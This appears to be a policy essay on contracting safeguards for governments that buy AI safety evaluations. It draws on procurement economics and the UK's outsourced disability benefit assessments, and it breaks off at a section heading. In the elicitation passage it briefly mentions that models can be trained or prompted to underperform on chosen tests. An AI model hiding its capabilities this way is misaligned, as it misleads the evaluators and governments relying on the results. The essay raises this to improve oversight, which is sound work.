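# Contract safeguards for governments that buy AI safety evaluations from private firms

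## What governments buy in an AI evaluation and how such contracts fail

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments want the most capable models tested because these models might help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and because their developers have a commercial interest in the result. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models themselves before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Governments also pay third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop, to do some or all of this work.

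Tests are difficult to buy because the buyer does not know the answer beforehand and often cannot check it afterwards. Suppose a firm reports that a model gave a novice no useful help with engineering a pathogen. The report could read the same whether the firm spent weeks or an afternoon trying to get such help from the model.

### What the supplier hands over

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any AI audit or evaluation into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Most of the less familiar work is in the development step, which *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes in more detail. Development starts with a risk model, an account of who might cause harm with an AI model and how. The evaluator turns that account into questions a test can plausibly answer, writes or collects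 the test tasks, and decides how to judge the results. It also works out the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out the most a model can do.

The evaluator then runs the tests with a harness, the software that gives the model the test tasks and records the results. Stein and colleagues note that even a plain benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, can require substantial engineering to prepare the data and make the tools work with the model. Experts then read the output, decide whether more tests are necessary, and write the report.

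A government that pays for all this can inspect some of it quite easily and some of it hardly at all.

| Part | What the buyer can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Whether the steps make sense to the government's own experts | Threats that the supplier never considered |
| Test tasks | A sample, item by item, with the answer keys | Whether success on the tasks predicts the real danger, and whether the tasks have leaked into training data |
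| Harness | The code, if the contract gives access to it | Faults that appear only with certain models or settings |
| Test runs | Logs, settings, number of attempts, computing bills | How hard and how cleverly the staff tried to make the model succeed |
| Expert judgement | A second expert's reading of the same records | How much care the first expert took |
| Report | Coverage, clarity, delivery date | Findings that someone softened or left out |

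Thurnherr and colleagues offer buyers a practical test: would a public body notice if a supplier delivered an evaluation that did not work, and how long would it take? Good documentation, established standards and replication by other researchers help. But the field has few standards so far, and confidential tasks are hard for outsiders to replicate.

Elicitation is the hardest part of an evaluation to secure by contract. A contract can require a hundred attempts per task, which the buyer can count in the logs, but it cannot require ingenuity. A high score proves that the model can do the task, provided the harness recorded it correctly. A low score is the result everyone would prefer, but careless testing is the easiest way to produce one, so it might not mean that the model is harmless. The model might also have hidden its ability, since researchers have shown that developers can train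 or prompt models to underperform on chosen tests.

The parts of an evaluation are also hard to separate. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that reading a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, and that some elicitation methods can be developed only through repeated trials on a particular model. A buyer that hires one firm for development and another for testing loses some of this knowledge in the handover. Hiring a single firm for all the work avoids that loss but leaves the knowledge with the firm.

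### Who pays the evaluator

Much third-party testing of AI involves no government money. A developer invites an outside organisation to examine a model before release, and may pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues report that these assessments are usually done under bespoke, confidential contracts, and that the developer can strongly influence their timing, scope and publication. The evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, where the failures at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

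Stein and colleagues argue that leniency helps an auditor get hired again when the audited company does the hiring, while good work helps when a public body does. They present this as an ideal and add that, in practice, many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting work.

Government payment therefore removes one source of pressure on the evaluator but leaves others. The evaluator still needs access to the developer's model, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator can be slow or reluctant to give it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body should negotiate access on the evaluator's behalf, which would also let that body see the terms between evaluator and developer. Some evaluators also earn money from AI developers, regardless of who pays for a particular test.

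The two arrangements also differ somewhat in what the buyer gets. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a check on a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They want investors, insurers and customers to be able to rely on the conclusions. A government that buys an evaluation usually wants an answer to a narrower question about a model, and it may want to keep that answer secret.

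### Doing the work in government or buying it

A government that needs an evaluation could also do the work itself. There is some disagreement about how much of it private firms should do.

Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, in fields such as aviation, medical devices, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the checking expensive. In aviation, officials help to develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors. The number of companies also mattered, because a public body can examine a handful of firms more easily than thousands.

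Stein and colleagues apply this to AI by dividing the work by depth of access. In a black-box test, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test gives access to the model's internal workings, and a gray-box test falls in between. They want public bodies directly involved in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks, possibly in teams with government-appointed experts. They would leave most governance audits, security audits and black-box tests to a private market under public oversight.

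The authors estimate that this could take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, with up to a dozen on a single threat. The estimate is rough because they scaled the staffing of existing regulators to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the result varies widely with the regulator used as a model. Medical device regulation gives 100 to 200 people, while nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. More importantly, the study describes who audits what but does not measure which regimes work. When it uses practice in industries such as aviation to recommend how AI should be audited, it assumes that regimes work well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk.

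Thurnherr and colleagues adopt much of this framework but apply it to developing tests, and they are more willing to pay outsiders. They compare four arrangements: the public body develops the evaluation alone, develops it jointly with contracted experts, funds third parties to work independently, or leaves the work to the AI company. In some cases, their choice depends on secrecy. They would keep in government a white-box test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, since developing it could require classified information. For a study of whether a model helps novices through unclassified information, they would fund several third parties and perhaps require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, because much useful work on biological risk involves nothing secret.

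In the longer term, they want a private market that public bodies oversee. One reason is that a country relying only on its government's AI institute would lose its testing capacity if the government cut the institute's budget. They accept that governments may have to subsidise evaluators for the first two to four years, or even take on some of their legal liability.

Brundage and colleagues go furthest, arguing for a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They say most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists and to keep up with the industry. They also see a danger in giving one institution too much power over AI oversight. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. Private auditors would get deep and secure access to model internals, and so would do the work that Stein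 and colleagues most want public bodies to do.

Several of the 2026 paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from such a market. But Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote all three papers, so they may differ as much in emphasis as in conviction. None of them offers direct evidence that public or private testers do better work on AI. The argument about secrecy seems sound to me for a fairly small set of tests. The argument about capacity concerns a constraint that a government can loosen by hiring, though slowly. In the meantime it will buy a good deal of work, whatever the ideal division between public and private testers. Even under the plan that relies most on private firms, it needs enough expertise of its own to tell good work from bad.

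### Low-balling, opportunism and lock-in

Low-balling means bidding below cost and expecting to recover the loss through later changes, extensions or renewals. Opportunism means that a supplier exploits gaps in the contract, or what the buyer cannot see, to gain at the buyer's expense. Lock-in means that replacing a supplier would cost so much that the buyer keeps it on worse terms than a new entrant would offer. These problems tend to occur together, because a supplier that expects to exploit gaps, or to be hard to replace, can afford to bid low.

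The economist Oliver Williamson gave the classic explanation of lock-in, chiefly in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many firms may compete for a contract at the outset, but once the winner has invested in assets that are worth far less outside that relationship, the buyer and the winner need each other and rivals can no longer easily compete. No contract can cover everything, so each unforeseen event reopens the bargaining, and each side can threaten to withhold what the other cannot get elsewhere.

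An evaluation contract creates such assets quickly. The supplier fits its harness to the government's secure computers, and its staff obtain clearances and learn why particular tasks were designed as they were. The government also accumulates results, which may not be comparable with a new supplier's scores. If they are not, the government cannot tell whether a model has become more dangerous or the test has changed. The switching cost therefore includes this loss of comparability as well as the money and time the buyer must spend to change supplier.

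The firm is at risk as well as the government. A firm that builds a harness for classified tasks has only one possible customer for it, and if it fears that the customer will force the price down later, it will invest less or ask for more money in advance. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, cite Williamson for the idea that investments of this kind need a long-term contract to protect them.

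Stein and colleagues apply asset specificity to auditing by asking how rare the auditor's skills are, which they measure by salary. That captures only part of Williamson's point. A highly paid machine-learning engineer is scarce, but dozens of employers could use her skills. Scarcity reduces the number of bidders, while lock-in comes from knowledge and tools that lose their value when the contract ends. A government could face either problem without the other.

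#### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

Hart and colleagues study the most ordinary form of opportunism, cutting costs without breaking any rule. Their main example is a private prison. The manager can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality, and nobody can specify either in advance. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, as when the manager hires cheaper guards. Effort *i* on improving quality yields gains of *β(i)* after expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit.

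Society does best when the manager cuts costs until *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and improves quality until *β′(i) = 1*. At the first point, the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the damage to quality, equals the cost of that effort. A private contractor cuts costs too far, to *c′(e) = 1*, because it needs no permission to cut them and does not bear the damage. It also improves quality too little, stopping at *β′(i)/2 = 1*, because it has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement and, in the model, receives half the gain.

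A public employee needs the government's consent for both kinds of change, and the government can partly replace her. Let *λ* be the share of the gains that the government cannot realise without her. Her conditions become *(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* and *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1*. She takes the damage to quality into account, but puts too little effort into both kinds of change.

The paper concludes from this that the contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is clearly better when cost cuts greatly damage quality and either improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do.

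Evaluation contracts closely fit the first condition. A supplier can save money by reusing old tasks, sending junior staff or ending elicitation once it has a presentable number, all without necessarily breaching the contract. Hart and colleagues assume that the quality lost through a cost cut never exceeds the money saved, though they say the opposite case would be easy to analyse. That opposite case is quite plausible for a dangerous-capability test, because saving a few days of work could leave a government wrongly confident about a model that millions of people will use. This strengthens the argument for doing the work in-house.

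The second condition favours contractors, because evaluation methods are young and improvements matter a great deal. The model therefore does not favour one choice for all evaluation work. It favours government staff for work where hidden shortcuts would do the most harm, and contractors for work that depends on new methods and that the buyer can check.

These results depend on who has the right to decide on changes that the contract does not mention. The authors remark in a footnote that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal title to it. Likewise with software, a government that holds legal title to the harness but lets the supplier alter it without asking has gained little.

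Hart and colleagues argue that competition helps where customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. The benefit is less clear where the government buys on the public's behalf. They also observe that a lazy or corrupt politician may write contracts that fail to protect the public, and that contracting out then locks the government into them.

#### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis ask how a buyer should pay when it cannot describe the whole job beforehand. Under a fixed-price contract the supplier keeps whatever it saves, while under a cost-plus contract the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus suits more complex projects.

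*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) gives a simplified version of the reasoning. The written plans cover whatever happens with probability *τ* and miss something with probability *1 − τ*. A fixed price keeps production costs lower, but when the plans miss something, the parties have to renegotiate and lose some of the project's value. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed price saves 0.1 in production costs and that renegotiation under it destroys 0.5 more than an adjustment under cost-plus would. Cost-plus is then better when *(1 − τ) × 0.5* exceeds 0.1, that is, when the chance of a gap is above one in five. A buyer can raise *τ* by writing fuller plans, but this costs more the more complex the project is.

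An evaluation of an AI model that does not exist yet seems likely to reach the one-in-five threshold, because the next model may use new tools, accept new kinds of input or have safeguards that the test designers never saw. In an earlier working paper, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) also concluded from the same economic model that the more complex a product is, the better it is for the buyer to make it internally.

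The evidence comes mostly from construction. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis studied private non-residential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000, and found that buyers negotiated 44 percent of the contracts and used open competitive bidding for only 18 percent. In the public sector, 97 percent were competitively bid. Private buyers tended to negotiate when projects were complex, and they tended to negotiate with larger, more experienced contractors. The researchers suspect that public buyers lose efficiency by auctioning complex work, but acknowledge that auctions guard against favouritism.

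*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting highway paving contracts to surprises costs 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. It also finds signs that bidders anticipate gaps in the contracts and bid accordingly.

One way to do so is skewed bidding. When a contract prices each item separately, a bidder can charge little for items whose quantities the buyer has overestimated and a lot for those it has underestimated, so that the total looks low when the contract is awarded. An evaluator could do the same by charging little for a standard test suite and high day rates for every retest. Luo and Takahashi (2022), in *Skewed Bidding and Risk Sharing*, find that both efficient and inefficient bidders can produce low bids this way, so a buyer can learn little from the lowest bid about who can do the job cheaply. Their simulations suggest that the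 buyer should carry the risk when a project's uncertainty is large, and the contractor should carry it when the uncertainty is small.

Under a cost-plus contract, a supplier has little reason to save and some reason to pad its hours. Such a contract also presupposes that the buyer can verify costs. Hart and colleagues assume the buyer cannot, so they rule out cost-sharing in their model. In an AI evaluation, computing bills and staff hours leave records that the buyer can check, but those records don't show how well the staff did the elicitation. Reimbursing costs would at least remove much of the profit from skipping hours of elicitation.

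### Low-balling in numbers

The standard account of low-balling comes from accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, asked why audit firms charge new clients less than the first year's work costs, and whether this compromises the firms' judgement. Her reasoning applies to any service in which a new supplier has to learn the job and the customer finds it troublesome to switch suppliers.

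In this example, a contract runs for one year with one renewal, and interest is zero. The work costs any supplier 1.0 a year. A new supplier also has start-up costs of 0.2 in its first year, for building the harness and training staff. Switching supplier costs the buyer 0.3.

Bidders look ahead to the renewal, so the analysis starts there. A rival taking over for the second year would have to charge 1.2 to break even, and the buyer would lose another 0.3 in the switch. Replacing the incumbent (the current supplier) would therefore cost the buyer 1.5. The incumbent can charge up to that amount for work that costs it 1.0, so it can gain up to 0.5.

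Every bidder in the first round can work out that winning brings an expected gain of 0.5 in the second year. The first year costs the winner 1.2, so a bidder breaks even over the two years at a first price of 0.7. If several firms compete, they push the first price down to that figure. The buyer then pays 0.7 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, or 2.2 in total, which is exactly what the supplier spends. The supplier makes no excess profit, even though the first price is well below cost and the second well above it.

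If the buyer makes replacement easier, so that start-up and switching costs fall to 0.1 each, a rival would need 1.1 for the second year and the buyer would lose 0.1 by changing. The renewal price therefore drops to 1.2. The incumbent gains 0.2 at renewal, and the first price rises to 0.9, for a total of 2.1.

The buyer has saved only 0.1 because the switching cost cancels out of the total price. With a yearly cost of *c*, a start-up cost of *K* and a switching cost of *S*, the renewal price is *c + K + S* and the competitive first price is *c − S*, so the two sum to *2c + K*. Competing bidders lower their first price by the extra *S* that the winner can charge at renewal.

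The supplier's stake in being renewed, however, falls from 0.5 to 0.2. In DeAngelo's account, this stake is what threatens the evaluator's independence, and the low first price is only a symptom of it. By the time the evaluator writes its report, it can no longer change the early loss, but a customer who dislikes the report can still take away the gain from renewal. A rule that only forbade bids below cost would leave the stake at 0.5 and let the supplier keep it as profit. The buyer would pay 1.2 and then 1.5, or 2.7 in all. This matters where procurement law allows a buyer to challenge an abnormally low bid.

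DeAngelo wrote about companies that hire their own auditors, so the customer is also the subject of the report. A government that buys an AI evaluation is not the one being tested, but its supplier still has reason to please whoever decides on the renewal, perhaps an official who has already told a minister that the safeguards work. The prospect of renewal encourages good testing if that official can recognise it, and otherwise encourages agreeable reports, punctual delivery and whatever else the official can see.

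Field evidence on how strongly such stakes bias judgement is mixed. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of individual audit offices, found that auditors were more conservative with their larger clients. Among companies in potential distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival. The study attributes this to auditors' concern for their reputation. I expect this concern to offer less protection in AI evaluation, because a company's collapse is public, whereas evaluation reports often stay confidential and a missed capability may never come to light. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"*, a laboratory study, was among the first to test the link between low-balling and independence in DeAngelo's theory. According to its abstract, the link had been neglected because field data were lacking. The figures above illustrate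 a mechanism, and no one has measured their equivalents for AI evaluators.

This assumes that several firms bid in the first round. If only one firm bids, no competitor forces it to give up the gain from renewal by lowering its first price. Even if it charges only its first-year cost, it keeps that gain.

| First round | Start-up and switching cost | First year | Renewal | Total | Stake in renewal |
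|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several bidders | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Several bidders | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| One bidder, charging first-year cost | 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| One bidder, charging first-year cost | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

With a single bidder, cheaper replacement saves the buyer 0.4 instead of 0.1, so the buyer now has a financial reason to want it as well as the concern about independence. A firm seeking more profit would charge more than its cost in the first year, up to what the government would spend doing the work with its own staff or what the evaluation is worth to the government. The renewal prices in the table also assume that a rival could take over in the second year. If none has appeared by then, only the government's ability to do the work itself or go without the test limits the renewal price.

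## Britain's disability benefit assessments: low bids and missed targets

Since 1998, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has paid private firms to assess people who claim benefits because of illness or disability. A doctor, nurse or physiotherapist checks what the claimant can do against set criteria and writes a report. The assessment usually takes place in person. An official who did not see it then decides the claim, relying heavily on the report.

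Most of the work concerns two benefits. Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) goes to people whose health limits their ability to work, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of a disability. Atos did the assessments for ESA and its predecessor from 2005 until early 2015, when a subsidiary of Maximus took over. For PIP, DWP signed regional contracts in 2012 that gave Atos about 77 percent of the work and Capita the rest.

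The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, has followed these contracts closely. So has the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that questions officials and suppliers about the auditors' findings. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *Contracted-out health and disability assessments* (2016). It puts the expected cost of about 7 million assessments between 2015 and 2018 at £1.6 billion. DWP expected to spend £92 billion on disability and incapacity benefits over the same three years.

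### What Atos promised

In its PIP tender for London and southern England, Atos wrote that it could use 56 NHS hospitals, 25 private hospitals and more than 650 physiotherapy practices, and that each partner had "contractually agreed" to provide rooms. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), MPs put these passages to Lisa Coleman of Atos. By then Atos had 96 sites in the region rather than about 740. According to the committee's chair, only four of the 16 NHS trusts Atos named were taking part.

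The tender had also said that 75 to 90 percent of claimants would live within 30 minutes of a centre. Coleman told the MPs that about 40 percent were travelling for more than an hour. Atos had planned to recruit only 63 health professionals itself and to find the equivalent of 840 more among its partners' employees, but it needed about twice the capacity it had expected.

Coleman denied that Atos had lied. She said the company had written the tender in three weeks and could not sign contracts with hospitals before it knew which regions it would win. If it had opened all the sites, each would have handled about three assessments a week. Macauley (2014) reported that Atos later added that DWP had known its true capacity and partners by the time the service started. These replies explain why Atos had no signed contracts, but not why its tender claimed to have them.

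DWP's explanation is more useful to other buyers. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Implementation of Personal Independence Payments nothing short of fiasco* (2014), officials said that they had not regarded the bids as contractual commitments. They had also ignored the bidders' records on ESA assessments, where Atos had performed poorly. Bidders have good reason to exaggerate if their promises can impress the buyer but will not bind them. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment Debate* (2014) shows that, four days after the committee published its findings, a minister told the House of Lords that Atos had won "in fair, open competition" and that the government would not reopen the award.

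Bidders also relied on poor assumptions from DWP, which expected 75 percent of claimants to need a face-to-face consultation and each consultation to take 75 minutes. The National Audit Office's *Personal Independence Payment* (2014) puts the actual figures at 97 to 98 percent and 120 minutes. The average claim therefore needed about 116 minutes of consultation instead of 56, so a firm that had priced its bid on DWP's figures had to do twice the work for the same fee.

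A proper trial would have revealed this. DWP started with a few areas in the north of England, but it was testing its computer system and telephone script and did not wait for claims to reach the end of the process. When it opened PIP to new claimants nationally in June 2013, it had made only 360 decisions. By late October it had made 16 percent of the decisions it had expected. Atos was returning 55 percent of its assessments on time and Capita 67 percent, while their contracts required 97 percent.

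### The price after Atos left

Meanwhile, the older ESA contract was failing. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the time Atos took to return a report rose from 10 weeks to 20, against a target of seven. During 2013 Atos told DWP that it wanted to leave early because it was worried about the contract's effect on claimants and on its own reputation, staff and profits. Under terms agreed in March 2014, it had to complete a revised number of assessments, have 700 health professionals in post at the handover, and pay DWP a settlement, partly as discounts on other services. It left about six months before the contract was due to end.

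The National Audit Office estimates that an ESA assessment cost £115 under Atos, in 2014 prices, and would cost £190 under Maximus, an increase of 65 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the lower figure comes from actual spending in 2011-12 without set-up costs, while the higher one comes from forecasts that include them. DWP also wanted more claimants seen in person, and health professionals had become more expensive. The average cost of hiring and training a health professional was £26,000 in spring 2014, while the cost for a London nurse was £44,000 in 2015-16. The auditors could not work out how much each factor contributed to the increase.

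Sources also disagree on the number of assessments. The Public Accounts Committee's *Department for Work and Pensions* reports £112.4 million for 738,000 assessments in 2011-12, while the auditors count about a million for the same money. The two bodies may have counted different kinds of assessment. On the lower count, Atos received about £152 per assessment, or £164 in 2014 prices, and the increase falls to about 16 percent.

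None of this proves that Atos deliberately bid below cost. The auditors withheld exact costs as commercially sensitive, and a price that was too low by 2013 might have looked adequate in 2005, three years before ESA existed. Low-balling also fits poorly with later events, since Atos got a three-year extension but then paid to leave, and the higher price went to its successor. It seems more likely that Atos misjudged its costs and that the contract left it with the risk of rising costs. Either way, the buyer had to find a new supplier at a higher price.

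Few firms wanted the work by then. DWP had received 42 expressions of interest in 2013, when it was considering regional ESA contracts, but it abandoned that plan the next spring. It then held a shorter national competition and invited four firms to negotiate, but only two made final bids. One experienced bidder withdrew because it could not meet the required number of assessments.

The handover went well, although fewer health professionals moved to Maximus than the contract had assumed. Atos transferred more than 1,400 staff and 30 assessment centres in four months, under a legal agreement in which all three parties promised to work together. DWP also took responsibility for the computer systems and premises, which Atos had wholly or partly provided. An incumbent is easier to replace when its staff and buildings can pass to the next supplier.

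### Targets, grades and deductions

The main terms changed from contract to contract. This table follows the National Audit Office's comparison.

| Term | Atos, ESA (2005) | Maximus, ESA (2014) | Atos and Capita, PIP (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fixed and variable unit costs | Target cost plus an incentive fee, with savings and overruns shared | Price per assessment, in volume bands |
| Annual volume target | None | 1.0 million, then 1.2 million | None |
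| Reports below standard | At most 5% | At most 5%, later 4% | At most 4%, later 3% |
| Reports returned as unusable | At most 1% | At most 1%, falling to 0.5% | At most 1%, falling to 0.5% |
| Limit on deductions | 30% of monthly invoice | The supplier's fee plus 5% of its costs | 15% of monthly invoice |
| Who bears cost increases | Supplier | Shared | Supplier |

#### Volume

DWP set Maximus's first-year target from the number of assessments it needed to achieve its planned benefit savings. It did not model how many assessments the available staff could do, and it rejected any bid that offered fewer than the target. Maximus assumed that 95 percent of recruits would still be in post after a month, but only about half finished their training. The company said that DWP knew the figure had been 70 percent under Atos and did not challenge its assumption. DWP replied that it had challenged optimistic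 bids and that suppliers accept the risks when they sign.

Maximus met the target for two months and then fell behind. In August 2015, it completed about 51,000 assessments against a target of 81,500. The contract allowed the parties to correct certain assumptions only once, up to ten days after the service began. That correction reduced the annual target from 1 million to 980,000, and a further change cut it to 911,000.

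#### Quality

Auditors graded a sample of finished reports against a written standard. For PIP, the auditors worked for the suppliers, and nobody independent checked their grades. The new ESA contract introduced a single independent audit team. Between September 2014 and August 2015, suppliers met only 13 percent of their targets for limiting substandard reports. At one point in 2014, more than half of Capita's sampled reports fell below the standard. Pring (2016) reported in *Atos, Maximus and Capita forced to admit assessment failures* that Capita's figure was 36 percent in August 2015 and that all three firms had expressed regret to MPs.

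But the suppliers usually did well on a second measure, the share of reports that DWP returned because officials could not use them to make a decision. Disability Lib Dems' *MPs condemn PIP and ESA medical system* (2016) summarises the Public Accounts Committee's figures, which show that 7 to 20 percent of sampled assessments fell below the standard but DWP returned only 1 percent.

The graded sample probably overstates serious failure, because a grader could mark a report down for spelling or too many abbreviations. The number of returned reports probably understates it, because an official reading a clear and complete report cannot tell if the assessor misunderstood the claimant. Grading might miss such errors because the grader also sees only the report. A second examination of the same claimant would be a better test. The environmental inspections in Gujarat, covered below, used a similar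 check for factory pollution.

DWP also relaxed a quality check as a backlog grew. New PIP assessors had needed five A grades in a row before their reports could go out without an individual audit, but in August 2013 DWP reduced this to four As and a B. The auditors later heard conflicting accounts of whether DWP had told suppliers to put volume or quality first.

#### Deductions

When a supplier missed a service level, DWP could deduct a "service credit" from its bill. In practice, a large part of these credits was never deducted. Suppliers could argue that outside events had caused the failure, or earn the money back through later performance, and DWP sometimes suspended the scheme. DWP applied only 10 percent of the credits that built up on the old ESA contract between 2005 and March 2012.

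DWP later enforced penalties more strictly. Between March 2014 and August 2015, Maximus paid £8 million of the £11 million in penalties it had incurred in six months, and Capita paid £5 million of £6 million. Atos paid only £6 million of £35 million on PIP, but £25 million of that came from two service levels that DWP had suspended while Atos recovered. Atos paid about 60 percent of the rest.

The limit on credits also mattered. In the first months of PIP, when the delays were building up, the two suppliers incurred only £1 million in credits between them. DWP could deduct at most 15 percent of a monthly invoice. Because it paid by the assessment, a supplier that completed few assessments sent small invoices, so the maximum deduction in pounds was lowest when the supplier was furthest behind.

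It is hard to show that deductions improved performance. The average PIP assessment took 29 weeks in mid-2014 and four weeks by August 2015, but over that period DWP also slowed the flow of new cases, and suppliers hired more staff under formal improvement plans. DWP took nine months to sign such a plan with Capita and twelve with Atos, and delays worsened during the negotiations. The auditors concluded that service credits are not enough when a supplier fails badly.

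Deductions gave suppliers strong reasons to favour some kinds of work. After DWP set separate targets for face-to-face and paper assessments, Maximus had a strong incentive to concentrate on face-to-face ones. It could lose all its profit by missing the volume targets, but it still missed them because it had too few trained assessors. The losses were also far larger than anything DWP could deduct. DWP had expected PIP to save about £0.8 billion in benefits by April 2015 but saved nothing, partly because of the delays and partly because other assumptions had changed.

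DWP got more from improving its own knowledge. It expanded its performance team from 48 people to 80, demanded weekly or daily data instead of monthly reports, and hired 18 health professionals to process some ESA claims and test changes. In 2015 it agreed an improvement plan with Maximus within weeks of spotting the shortfall.

### Appeals as an outside check

A claimant who disagrees with a decision can ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal's rulings provide a measure of quality that neither DWP nor the supplier controls. In 2013, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee doubted the accuracy of DWP's decisions because tribunals had overturned them in 38 percent of appeals, according to Personnel Today. Ten years later, the committee called the process "inherently judgement based" and observed that claimants often challenged decisions successfully.

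However, a successful appeal does not prove that the assessor did bad work. The tribunal judges DWP's decision, and the official who made it may have misread a sound report or lacked evidence that the claimant produced later. The contracts also left the risk of wrong decisions with DWP, so an overturned decision cost the supplier nothing directly.

The people who appeal are not typical either, because they have lost and have the energy or help to continue. At the 2014 hearing, a charity in east London said it had sent advocates with seven of its ten successful PIP claimants and with none of the five who were refused. These few cases are only an anecdote, but they suggest that a result may depend a lot on the support a claimant has. Appeals also reveal only the mistakes that leave claimants with too little, because nobody appeals against an award that is too generous.

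Appeals also arrive late. The courts service had prepared for 1,000 Personal Independence Payment (PIP) appeals by October 2013 but received 13, because so few claimants had been given a decision.

### The current contracts and Scotland's alternative

DWP started new five-year contracts in September 2024. The government had told the UK Parliament in October 2023 that one supplier would handle all health assessments in each area, whichever benefit they were for. Serco and Ingeus joined Maximus and Capita as suppliers, and Atos won no areas. Each firm is the only supplier in its area until 2029, but DWP has other experienced firms to turn to if one fails. It used this advantage in 2013, when it let Capita begin reassessing existing claimants but delayed reassessments in most areas served by Atos.

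DWP also plans to build its own case-management system, which should make suppliers easier to replace. MPs warned that contractors could blame missed standards on problems with the new system, according to Civil Service World's *MPs sound alarm on DWP’s £1bn Health Transformation Programme*. DWP had trouble delivering an earlier tool, an electronic system for recording PIP assessments that it was supposed to supply by October 2013. Two years later suppliers still could not use it for most claims, which cost DWP an estimated extra £76 million. The National Audit Office also warned that DWP had no earlier example of successfully changing a service across several contracts while running parts of it in-house, as Think Digital Partners' *NAO issues warning to DWP over transformation plans* (2023) reported.

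When Scotland gained control of its own disability benefits, it passed the Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018, which requires employees of public bodies to carry out any assessments for those benefits. Adult Disability Payment, which replaced PIP for new Scottish applicants in 2022, uses practitioners employed by Social Security Scotland, a government agency. DWP and its contractor still assess Scottish claimants' ability to work.

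The Scottish arrangement removes the profit from hurried assessments and the supplier's stake in contract renewal. It follows the reasoning of Hart and colleagues, who favour public employees where hidden cost cuts do serious harm. But a public agency still has to find enough nurses and therapists, and its managers can also put speed before care. Scotland changed how it gathers evidence at the same time, and holds a consultation only when it cannot get the information another way. So fewer appeals or better decisions would not by themselves show that public employment was the cause.

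### Why sampling works less well for AI evaluations

DWP could measure its suppliers' performance because they did the same job hundreds of thousands of times. If 5 percent of a supplier's reports are bad, a random sample of 300 will usually give an estimate between about 2.5 and 7.5 percent. That is precise enough to tell an acceptable supplier from one that fails a third of the time. The buyer can repeat the sampling every month and compare regions.

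A government might buy six AI evaluations in a year. Even if it rechecks all six and finds them sound, it has learned little about the supplier's reliability, because a supplier that botches one job in three would still produce six good ones in a row about 9 percent of the time. The six may also have little in common. A test of help with cyberattacks and a test of help with pathogens need different experts and tasks, so a single pass rate would obscure differences in how well the supplier does each.

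Sampling can still help within a single evaluation, which may involve thousands of attempts at test tasks. The buyer can reread a random selection of attempts to estimate how often the supplier recorded or scored them wrongly. Sampling cannot detect a mistake that affects every attempt in the same way, such as a poor choice of tasks or weak elicitation, because every attempt in the sample will contain it.

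AI evaluation also lacks a good substitute for appeals. A developer has a reason to contest a report if the evaluator rates its model dangerous, and may know the model well enough to find a real mistake. But if the evaluator wrongly rates the model safe, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may never see the report.

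## Britain's tax authority: the cost of replacing an incumbent supplier

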